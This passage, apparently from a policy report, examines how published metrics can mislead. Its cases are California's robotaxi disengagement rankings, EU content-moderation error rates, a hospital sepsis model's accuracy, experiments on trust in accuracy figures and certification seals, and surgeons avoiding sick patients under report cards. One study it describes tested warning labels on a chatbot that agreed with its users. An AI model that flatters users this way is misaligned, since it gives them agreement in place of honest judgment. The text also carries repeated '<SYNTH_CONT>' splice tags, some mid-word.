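The choice of route can matter as much as the definition of a disengagement. Suppose two companies have identical cars that disengage once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a freeway. The company that does 90 percent of its driving in the city will average about 1,100 miles per disengagement, and the one that does 90 percent on the freeway will average about 6,900. If the first company made its car twice as reliable on both kinds of road, it would still average only about 2,200 miles and appear far behind.

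Cruise, then owned by General Motors, did almost all its California testing in San Francisco. Bigelow reported that a Cruise executive told the state the company sought out the hardest situations there. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the state's data did not record the type of road, so readers could not adjust for it. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) proposes mapping each intervention and reporting results separately for each type of road.

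The number of miles matters too. For 2019, Tesla reported one automated trip of 12 miles, with no disengagements. A car that disengaged every four miles on average would have had about a 5 percent chance of completing that trip without one, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a safety test with no failures.

Driving more miles would not be enough to make companies' disengagement rates comparable. *New CA DMV Numbers*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, lists 60,682 miles per disengagement for Zoox in 2025 and 19,234 for Waymo. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements over the distance it drove, but it had 20, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Zoox may have had a better car, easier routes or a narrower definition of disengagement, and the two rates alone don't show which.

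### The "horse race" and the companies' objections

Journalists ranked the companies anyway. Insurance Journal (2018) put Waymo "out ahead of rivals" on what it called a key measure of performance. The blog Safe Autonomy (2020) called the yearly rankings "the great disengagement metric horse race". *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) named Waymo and Cruise as the leaders, with 29,944.69 and 28,520.34 miles per disengagement. Printing the rates to a hundredth of a mile suggests a precision they did not have.

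The DMV warned against such comparisons. A spokesman told Claims Journal that companies tested "in different ways, locations and conditions", and the department repeated the warning in its 2026 press release. The warning seems to have had little effect. Consumer Watchdog ranked the companies on the new data and said in its headline that Nuro, which supplies technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. But Nuro's 646 miles between disengagements was an average. If the disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

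Companies objected to the measure but sometimes cited it when it favored them. In a blog post, Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved and wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better". A year later it said that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Tracking one company's progress with the rate, as Waymo had done, is easier to defend than ranking companies by it, but Waymo now rejected that use too. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid and others seemed "disingenuous", since the companies themselves explained too little about each disengagement.

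The most serious objection was that the measure could change how people drove. Chris Urmson, then Aurora's chief executive, said it could make safety drivers reluctant to switch on the automated system in difficult spots. Kyle Vogt of Cruise argued that it pushed companies to test and hold demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Both men ran companies that were judged by the measure, and neither statement is evidence of how often drivers or companies behaved this way.

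The reports still gave the public information that other states did not require. They showed who was testing, where and how much, and they let readers roughly compare a company's results with its earlier ones. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which is a good reason to ask what changed, even if the cause was harder routes. The state could also demand better reports. Consumer Watchdog reported that in 2018 the DMV made eight companies add detail to vague entries such as "perception discrepancies".

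Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the error lies in treating monitoring records as if they were designed for comparison. They propose that anyone making a comparison first state the ability in question, the outcome measured, the opportunities for failure, the driving conditions and the standard of comparison. Federal crash reports fail this test because they don't include the miles driven. A study of 7.14 million Waymo miles without a human driver comes closer because it compares crash rates with benchmarks for human drivers. But Waymo took part in the study, and outsiders lack the mileage data needed to repeat it fully.

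### What replaced the disengagement report

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that drop the requirement to file disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the regulation's legal definition was narrower.

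Companies must now report system failures, vehicles that get stuck, hard braking, crashes and miles driven. Under the proposed definition in the February press release, hard braking means that the car slows by at least 3 meters per second, with a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies have little room to interpret that definition, but they have more with system failures, which count only when a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. If a driver takes over because the software made a poor decision while working as designed, a company might argue that nothing had failed.

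The new rules cover some of what the old ones missed, including miles driven in commercial service. But California's DMV also made concessions to the industry, such as dropping a plan to make companies describe the causes of each hard-braking event, which it accepted would be burdensome. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out what companies must report to the state but does not commit the department to publishing it. If the department doesn't publish the data, the misleading rankings will end, but the public will no longer be able to see how the tests are going.

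Regulators can act without a good summary rate. California's DMV later barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Error rates for automated content moderation

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content. Under Article 15, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal a tool that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

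The article does not define "error". Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 2 percent, the share of all removals that it reversed, or 40 percent, the share of appeals that succeeded. If it had people recheck a random sample of removals, they might find that 8 percent were wrong, which is higher than 2 percent because many users never appeal. A platform that made appeals harder would lower the 2 percent figure without making its removals more accurate.

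All three figures also ignore harmful posts that the software missed. To estimate how many it missed, people would have to check a sample of the posts that stayed up. Overall accuracy hides the problem as well, because software that removes nothing is 99 percent accurate if one post in 100 breaks the rules.

Because platforms' reports varied, the European Commission adopted standard templates in November 2024. Platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025, for reports due in early 2026. Common categories and reporting periods make the reports easier to compare. But two error rates in the same column are comparable only if the platforms chose and checked their samples in the same way, just as two impact ratios are comparable only if the auditors used the same reference group.

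### The sepsis model and the label for clinical software

Hospitals use software to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and measured 0.63.

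The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. The model would rank 76 to 83 of 100 such pairs correctly according to Epic's figures, but 63 according to the Michigan result.

Part of the gap may come from how each side counted cases. Wong and colleagues got 0.63 when they treated each hospital stay as one case, and 0.72 to 0.76 when they judged predictions by whether sepsis followed within 4 to 24 hours. A hospital comparing two models would need to know which method each developer had used. The study also covered a single health system, so the model may have done better or worse elsewhere.

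Even a correct area under the curve doesn't measure how useful the alerts are. About 66 of every 1,000 stays in the study involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged a third of those (22) and missed the rest. It also flagged 17 percent of the other 934 stays (about 159), so only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

A federal rule known as HTI-1 later required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users this kind of information about predictive tools, but it set no minimum score for them. From January 2025, any predictive tool supplied with the software had to come with 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, and how the developer had tested it and would monitor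 it. They also listed results on outside data separately from results on data from the same source as the training data, which was the comparison that mattered in the sepsis case.

When the government finalized the rule, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access to the labels only to "a limited set of identified users." This gave the information to people who could use it, since hospitals, unlike patients, can switch off a weak model. But outside researchers could not collect the labels and compare them, as other researchers have done with New York's bias audits.

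In December 2025, the health department's technology office proposed abolishing the labels in a rule called HTI-5. It cited "a lack of demonstrated clinical utility" and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Busy clinicians may well have ignored the labels, but the requirement was less than a year old, so the lack of evidence that it helped patients was only weak evidence that it did not.

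The office finalized HTI-5 in October 2026. It had planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria (Covington, 2026) but removed 14. It still eliminated the labels, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most changes take effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and the rest on January 1, 2027, according to the text of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Hospitals can still demand test results in their contracts, but a small clinic will have less power to do so than a large hospital system.

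## Experiments on how people read published results

The US government abolished its labels for clinical software partly because nobody had shown that they helped. Researchers can test whether such information helps by randomly giving people different versions of it and comparing what they conclude. In these experiments, true statements have often misled readers, but a few formats have greatly improved people's choices. No published experiment appears to have tested job seekers on a real New York bias audit, so the evidence comes from other kinds of AI system, from medicine and from finance.

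### How a stated accuracy figure changes trust

For *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each of 40 speed dates, a participant predicted whether one dater would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on an earlier set of daters. Each figure was true, because the researchers had built four models with those scores. But on the 40 dates in the experiment, all four models made the same predictions, 80 percent of which were right.

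Participants who read a stated accuracy of 90 or 95 percent switched to the model's answer more often than those who read 60 or 70 percent or no figure. The stated accuracy explained 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched over the first 20 dates. The researchers then told participants how often they and the model had been right, and over the next 20 dates the stated accuracy explained only 1.4 percent. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

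Continuing to rely on the stated figure may have been reasonable. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would get 16 or fewer of 20 dates right about 13 percent of the time, so 20 dates were too few to overturn an earlier test on 500 daters. But this holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones, which someone reading a published score usually can't check.

Two further experiments varied how well participants saw the model perform. In one, 757 people read that the model's accuracy was either 60 or 90 percent. The figure still affected those who then saw the model get everything right, but it had no detectable effect on those who saw the model get only 55 percent right. In the other, 1,042 people read a figure of either 50 or 90 percent, and with this wider gap the figure affected even those who saw the model perform poorly. Participants also followed a model more often if they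 had seen it do well, whatever figure they had read.

So experience with a tool partly corrects the impression left by a published figure. An employer can get some experience by watching how the tool's recommendations turn out, but a rejected applicant gets none and may never learn more about the tool than the published figure.

Merely seeing an accuracy figure can reassure people. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with a model's help. They trusted the model's answers more when told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, such as five right answers in every ten. The study predates today's chatbots, and people who use AI every day may react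 differently.

### What people understand about fairness measures

An impact ratio is harder to interpret than an accuracy figure. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained rules for fair hiring in everyday language and tested whether people could apply them. Under the simplest rule, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants, which is the same as requiring an impact ratio of 1.0 between women and men.

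In the first survey, 147 people answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions correctly. In the second, 349 people each received one of four rules, this time with pictures. After the researchers removed questions that did not measure understanding reliably, the average score was 53 percent. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so someone who guessed would get about half of those right.

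People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school, after adjusting for which rule they received. The hardest rule required equal rejection rates for qualified men and qualified women. Participants scored 11 points lower on it than on the simplest rule, and several objected that an employer should not reject qualified people at all.

In the second survey, people who felt confident about applying the rule scored no better than people who did not. Companies therefore can't rely on readers to notice when they have misunderstood a fairness figure. People who understood a rule better also tended to like it less. The correlation was very weak (−0.11, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but Saha and colleagues worry that people who understand bias least may be the least likely to protest.

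A later experiment suggests that better understanding can reduce trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people charts of biased models, with or without explicit values for how much each factor affected the result and in which direction. Explicit values raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and awareness of bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. Lower trust was the right response because the models were biased, but a company may see a format that lowers trust as a failure even when the tool is bad.

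### Silence and complicated reports

According to the unraveling argument, readers should assume the worst about a company that stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender has private information and may reveal or withhold it, and a receiver has to guess what it is. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly found out afterward what the sender had withheld. Job applicants rarely find that out, so the experiment supports making disclosure compulsory.

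But a company that has to publish can still make its report hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), the same researchers required senders to report a number truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. The 294 participants, all aged 25 or under, played 30 rounds and switched between the roles of sender and receiver. In each round the sender learned a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose whether to show it directly or as a list of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. For example, a sender with a 3 could show "3" or "8, −6, 5, −4". The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

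If receivers understood these incentives, they would treat a long list as a sign of a low number, and every sender whose number was above 1 would then keep the report simple. Senders actually used lists of five or fewer numbers less than half the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72 percent of senders chose a list of at least 15 numbers. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72 percent chose a list of five or fewer.

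The long lists were profitable because they misled enough receivers, though not all of them. On average, receivers guessed 1.2 too high when the secret number was 1, 0.9 too high when it was 2, and about 0.4 too low when it was 9 or 10. The median guess was correct for every number.

Jin and colleagues found two likely reasons why participants overestimated the numbers in complicated reports. About 13 percent of participants thought that such reports concealed higher numbers than they really did, and 34 percent overestimated their own score on an addition test. Both groups made larger overestimates in the game. Seeing the true number after every round did not correct the overestimates, although the same kind of feedback had made receivers more suspicious when senders reported nothing.

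Complexity in the game served only to confuse, but a system card has to be fairly complicated to describe a weapons test properly. Cutting the detail would hurt specialists, who can spend hours on a system card and would not make simple errors of addition. It would be better for the law to require a short summary and fix its format, so that the company can't choose a complicated format when its results are bad.

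### Favorable wording and disclosed conflicts of interest

The sentence a company puts next to a number can change what even expert readers conclude from it. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) had 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half read a version with "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, and half read a version from which the researchers had removed the spin.

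The clinicians then rated how likely the treatment was to help patients, from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large. Vendors' descriptions of bias audits, such as Harver's "fair and unbiased", give a similarly favorable interpretation to readers with much less training than these clinicians.

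Readers may not correct for such wording even when they know that the writer has something to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse. In their experiment with 147 students, some participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had examined the jars closely. Some of the advisers earned more when the estimate was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average if they did not have to reveal this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

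The estimators who learned about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration, so they earned less than the estimators who didn't know about it. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made the advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and that they also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

An auditor who calculates a prescribed ratio has much less freedom than someone guessing the value of a jar of coins, but a developer that chooses its own safety tests has more freedom than the auditor. A note that the developer paid for its own evaluation would be honest, but readers still would not know how much to discount the result. Rules that limit the developer's choice of tests would address the problem more directly.

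### Seals and warning labels

Many people will never read an audit and will see only a label saying that a system passed one. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. They eased concerns about data protection more than concerns about how well a system worked.

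In three studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also found that labels increased trust in AI and the intention to use it. After seeing labeled systems, people trusted unlabeled ones less. This gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it would also reduce trust in good systems that have no label.

Other researchers found little or no effect. In an experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), *In seal we trust?*, seals generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system, although they did increase trust among people who trusted the organization that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verified the system itself, but they understood those seals least. People may also respond to certification less than they say they value it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites surveys in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated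 financial advice called certification very important when choosing an adviser.

A "trust tipping point" could explain the conflicting results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes this as the theory that labels have the most effect on moderately trustworthy systems and less on very good or very bad ones. Differences in the labels, the issuers and the people surveyed could also explain the results.

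A seal informs people if it leads them to trust good systems more than bad ones. If vendors can get it easily and it raises trust in every system that carries it, it gives false reassurance. These studies show that a label can sometimes raise trust, but not that it helped people tell good systems from bad.

Warnings can change what people think of a system without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) randomly assigned 2,610 people to one of four versions of a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. One had no label, one disclosed only that the system was an AI, one disclosed its tendency to agree, and one described the possible effects of that tendency. The plain AI disclosure had no detectable effect.

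The two more specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral judgment by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. They also made people slightly less likely to say they would return to it, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. An experiment that measured only trust would have made these warnings look more useful than they were.

### Job advertisements that mention an audit

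The experiments closest to a New York posting are in *Who wants to be hired by AI?* (Xiong and Kim, 2025). Xiong and Kim invented a company and varied what its job advertisements said about AI in hiring. Some advertisements mentioned a third-party audit, and others said that applicants could get information about the company's use of AI. Xiong and Kim modeled both statements on the city's rules but presented them as voluntary, because participants might not know the law.

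The researchers' summary, *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*, reports that people had a better opinion of the company and trusted it more when its advertisement mentioned an audit or offered information. Mentioning an audit improved opinions more than offering information when the advertisement also said that AI made hiring faster, but offering information worked better when the advertisement discussed unconscious bias. Participants generally doubted that AI could reduce bias, even when a third party audited it.

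In the sample advertisement that Xiong and Kim quote, the company says that a third party audits its AI "to ensure ethical hiring practices" but gives no results. A company whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.6 could gain trust by truthfully saying that it had hired an auditor. Local Law 144 requires such a company to publish the ratio too, but that protects only applicants who find and understand the audit.

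The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler with nearly 250 people. A reassuring statement that a hiring algorithm had already made 1,000 unbiased decisions made them think the process was less fair. People may be more suspicious of an employer that vouches for its own software than of one that mentions an outside check, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

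### Formats that led to better choices

The most successful format in this literature is the drug facts box, a short table of a drug's benefits and side effects that shows how many people had each outcome with the drug and with a placebo or another drug. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) tested it in two randomized trials with about 450 adults in total. The control groups saw real drug advertisements, including the page of small print, and the other groups saw the same advertisements with the box instead of the small print.

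In one trial, people chose between two heartburn drugs, one of which worked clearly better. Of those who saw the boxes, 68 percent said they would take the better drug if both were free, compared with 31 percent of the control group. In the other trial, 72 percent of those who saw the box could say how much a statin reduced the risk it was meant to lower, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Nearly two-thirds of the control group overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

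Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, tested how a simple presentation of costs affected real borrowing. Customers at a national payday lending chain, which makes small, expensive loans that last until the borrower's next payday, received their cash in envelopes. Some envelopes showed how the fees on a typical loan would add up in dollars over up to three months, next to the cost of borrowing the same amount on a credit card. Customers who received these envelopes took out about 11 percent fewer payday loans over the next four months. Most still borrowed, and many may have had no cheaper way to get the money.

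Both formats gave readers an amount they cared about and the corresponding amount for an alternative, and someone other than the seller chose each format. Seals and favorable summaries leave out the amount. A stated accuracy of 50 percent is an amount, but readers who don't know how accurate guessing would be can't tell that it is worthless. In the secret-number game, the receivers had all the information they needed, but the sender had chosen the form to suit its own interests.

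An impact ratio compares selection rates without showing them, so a ratio of 0.75 could mean a gap of 15 people per hundred or of only 2. New York's audits already contain the selection rates, so a city template could list them before the ratio, as counts out of 100 for the job in question.

Readers' opinions of a format are a poor guide to whether it works, because a format can be quick and pleasant to use and still leave people with the wrong idea. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), developers rated a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits 67 out of 100 for usability on average, and a full report 59. Reuel and colleagues developed a standard format that replaces technical warnings with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." When they interviewed people about it, most of the comments were positive, and one participant said it saved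 a "huge" amount of time. With the charts of biased models, the version that people understood better was the one that reduced their trust.

Published results, however well presented, can only help people who have a choice to make. A patient can ask for the other drug, but an applicant who needs a job may apply regardless of the results in the table. Experiments on job seekers would therefore have to measure what people understood as well as what they did.

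Researchers could easily run such an experiment by inventing a hiring tool whose true effect on each group they know and writing an audit of it in the style of a real posting. They could give each job seeker one of four versions: that audit, one that starts with counts out of 100, one that adds a plain statement about uncertainty, or only a sentence saying that an audit exists. They could then ask how the tool treats each group at that job and whether the person would apply. If half of the readers of the current format drew the right conclusion, about 390 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to 60 percent. Researchers should test each version with both a fair tool and an unfair one, because applicants need a format that helps them tell the two apart.

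## Field evidence from medicine

Experiments on readers leave out the people whose results are published, who may change their behavior once outsiders can see those results. Medicine has experience with this because US authorities have published hospital report cards since 1986. Some published death rates were too noisy to identify bad surgeons, and others gave doctors a reason to avoid very sick patients. But drug companies became more open about failed trials after new rules required them to register trials and report their results.

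### Too few operations to reveal a bad surgeon

In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. According to *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016), Walker and colleagues warned at the time that the figures could lead to "false complacency" among surgeons and the public, because each surgeon performs too few operations for a bad surgeon's death rate to stand out.

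The problem is statistical power, the chance that a check detects a real fault. Harrison and colleagues calculated it for six kinds of operation in the UK. The median surgeon who removed colon cancers had 55 cases in three years, and 3 percent of patients nationally died within 90 days. An average surgeon with 55 cases would expect 1.65 deaths, and a surgeon with three times the average death rate would expect about five. Harrison and colleagues found that the published figures would flag only about 20 in 100 surgeons whose true death rate was three times the average. Catching 90 in 100 would require more than 200 cases per surgeon.

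The result depends partly on which limit the reviewer chooses. The study's method sets the upper limit for 55 cases at about 11.4 percent, which a surgeon would exceed with seven deaths. The table shows the exact probabilities for that limit and two less strict ones.

| Deaths that trigger a review | Average surgeon flagged (3% death rate) | Bad surgeon flagged (9% death rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2.4% | 56% |
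| 6 or more | 0.6% | 37% |
| 7 or more | 0.1% | 22% |

If all 742 colon surgeons in the data were average and had 55 cases each, the five-death limit would wrongly flag about 18 of them, and the seven-death limit about one. But even the five-death limit would miss 44 percent of surgeons with triple the average death rate. A normal result is therefore weak evidence that a surgeon is safe. In the actual data, all but one of the surgeons across the six kinds of operation had acceptable results.

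The problem is worse when deaths are rarer. About 0.07 percent of patients die in hospital after weight-loss surgery, and the average surgeon in the data had performed 75 such operations. A surgeon with five times the usual death rate would have a 77 percent chance of having no deaths in that many operations. A perfect record over a small number of cases is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event, and the same is true of an AI safety test that finds no failures.

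Hospitals have more cases than single surgeons, but often too few for their death rates to be reliable. *In-hospital mortality after stomach cancer surgery in Spain* explains that a US health agency approved death rates for eight operations as measures of hospital quality. Dimick and colleagues objected that some hospitals perform some of these operations too rarely for the measure to be appropriate. Cancer surgery has the same problem. According to *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults*, over three years a quarter of US hospitals performed fewer than ten cancer operations on the patients studied.

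A Dutch study, *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, calculated how much worse than the benchmark a hospital's results would have to be for the difference to be statistically significant. For one major pancreas operation, the benchmark death rate was 2.7 percent. At a hospital that performed the required minimum of 20 operations a year, the death rate over two years would have to reach about 14 percent.

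Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring common outcomes that matter to patients, such as complications, and analyzing rare ones mainly by hospital. A hospital's combined result can hide a bad surgeon, however, because a good surgeon's patients can offset a bad one's. Common outcomes can be noisy too. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis of 2,724 doctors in Illinois in which seven outcome measures had a median reliability of 0.1, meaning that real differences between the doctors typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their measured results.

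Bias audits of small employers and weapons tests with few participants also have low statistical power. Developers of automated tests can easily increase it by adding questions, but surgeons and small employers can't add cases at will.

Publication can reassure people who never look at the figures. In *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, English heart surgeons told interviewers that few patients wanted to discuss the published results. One said that patients "are reassured we are actually happy enough to publish it". This is the surgeons' impression, and patients might give a different account. But it matches the experiment in which people trusted a job advertisement more when it mentioned an audit without giving the results.

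### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient could see signs of illness that the states' data missed. Surgeons could therefore improve their published rates by declining patients who were sicker than the data showed.

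In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested whether this happened, using records from 1987 to 1994 of Medicare patients, nearly all of them over 65. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states. Subtracting one change from the other removes any trend that affected the whole country, such as better drugs.

Dranove and colleagues also compared bypass patients with heart attack patients, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have no control over who has a heart attack. If report cards led surgeons to avoid sicker patients, bypass patients in the two states should have become healthier while heart attack patients did not. The researchers measured illness by what hospitals had spent on each patient in the previous year. The table shows how average spending changed between 1990 and 1994, adjusted for inflation.

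| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere. Bypass patients became clearly healthier in the states with report cards but hardly changed on average elsewhere. In nearby Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, which had no report cards, the measure of bypass patients' illness also fell, but by only 1.6 percent. Surgeons' accounts also suggest that report cards led them to avoid sicker patients. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes another survey, in which 66 percent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform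 a bypass on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. New York published results for bypasses but not for torn aorta repairs.

Sicker heart attack patients, defined as those hospitalized during the previous year, did worse under report cards. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average rate of around 9 percent for all heart attack patients. Their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. The evidence on deaths is weaker. When Dranove and colleagues assumed that New York's report cards took effect in 1993, the sicker patients' one-year death rate rose by 0.8 points. When they assumed 1991, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

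Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending rose for both healthier and sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Earlier studies of New York had reached the opposite conclusion. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) credited the report cards with large improvements in care. Peterson's group estimated that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 0.7 percentage points more there than elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues found a similar result when they looked only at patients who had the operation, with deaths within a year down by about 1 percentage point, so the disagreement is mainly about which patients to count.

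An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 people could benefit from a bypass. Of the 800 who are fairly healthy, 2 percent die after surgery. Of the 200 who are very sick, 12 percent die with surgery and 20 percent without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 40 people die, and the published death rate is 4.0 percent. If surgeons turn away 100 of the very sick, 28 of their 900 patients die, and the published rate falls to 3.1 percent. But 20 of the 100 people they turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 40 to 48.

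Some of the improvement in New York may still have been real. Dranove and colleagues cite evidence that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones gained market share. In their data, more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Only two states were publishing, so some other local change could also explain part of the harm. Comparing those states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey weakened several findings but left a clear increase in heart failure among the sicker patients.

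The data also end within four years of the first report card, so they would miss any bad surgeons who stopped operating later and any others who improved later. In Norway, which has published hospital survival rates since 2011, several hospitals started improvement projects and some raised their survival rates over four years, according to *30-Day Survival Probabilities as a Quality Indicator for Norwegian Hospitals*. The passage describing these gains does not compare them with results at hospitals elsewhere, so other improvements in care may explain them.

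Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because doctors have less control over who falls ill. The same principle applies to AI tests whenever the tested company controls which cases count. An employer could send the applicants whom its software handles badly to a human recruiter, and a bias audit covering only those the software scored would then look better. Reporting results for everyone who applied would fix this. A benchmark that counts every question avoids the problem, because a model can't improve its score by refusing the hard ones.

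### Nursing homes that grade themselves

Medicare's website gives every US nursing home an overall rating of one to five stars. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) examined this system. At the time, each rating started from an inspection by government-certified inspectors. The home then reported its own staffing and quality measures, each of which also earned one to five stars. Five stars on a self-reported part could raise the overall rating and one star could lower it, so a home with three stars from the inspectors could end up with anything from one to five.

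Nursing homes' self-reported ratings improved quickly. About 40 percent of homes had four or five stars for their quality measures in 2009, and about 60 percent did by 2013, while the distribution of inspection ratings hardly changed. Homes also had a financial reason to seek more stars. In California, the average daily profit per resident was $10.44 at three-star homes and $16.88 at five-star homes.

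Han and colleagues used data on 1,219 California homes to test whether care had improved as much as the ratings. If it had, homes that reported good results should also have done well in inspections. But self-reported ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inspection ratings from the same year, and a slightly negative one (−0.09) with those from the next year. The two ratings measure different things, so they need not agree closely, but a lasting improvement in care should have shown up somewhere in the inspections.

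The researchers then examined complaints about the homes. The table shows that, among homes with four stars overall, complaints still varied with the inspectors' ratings.

| Stars from inspectors | Average number of complaints |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 |

Someone choosing between two four-star homes could pick one with nearly four times as many complaints as the other. But among homes that inspectors gave three stars, the average number of complaints was between 3.9 and 4.9 whatever the overall rating, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the extra stars gave families almost no information about complaints.

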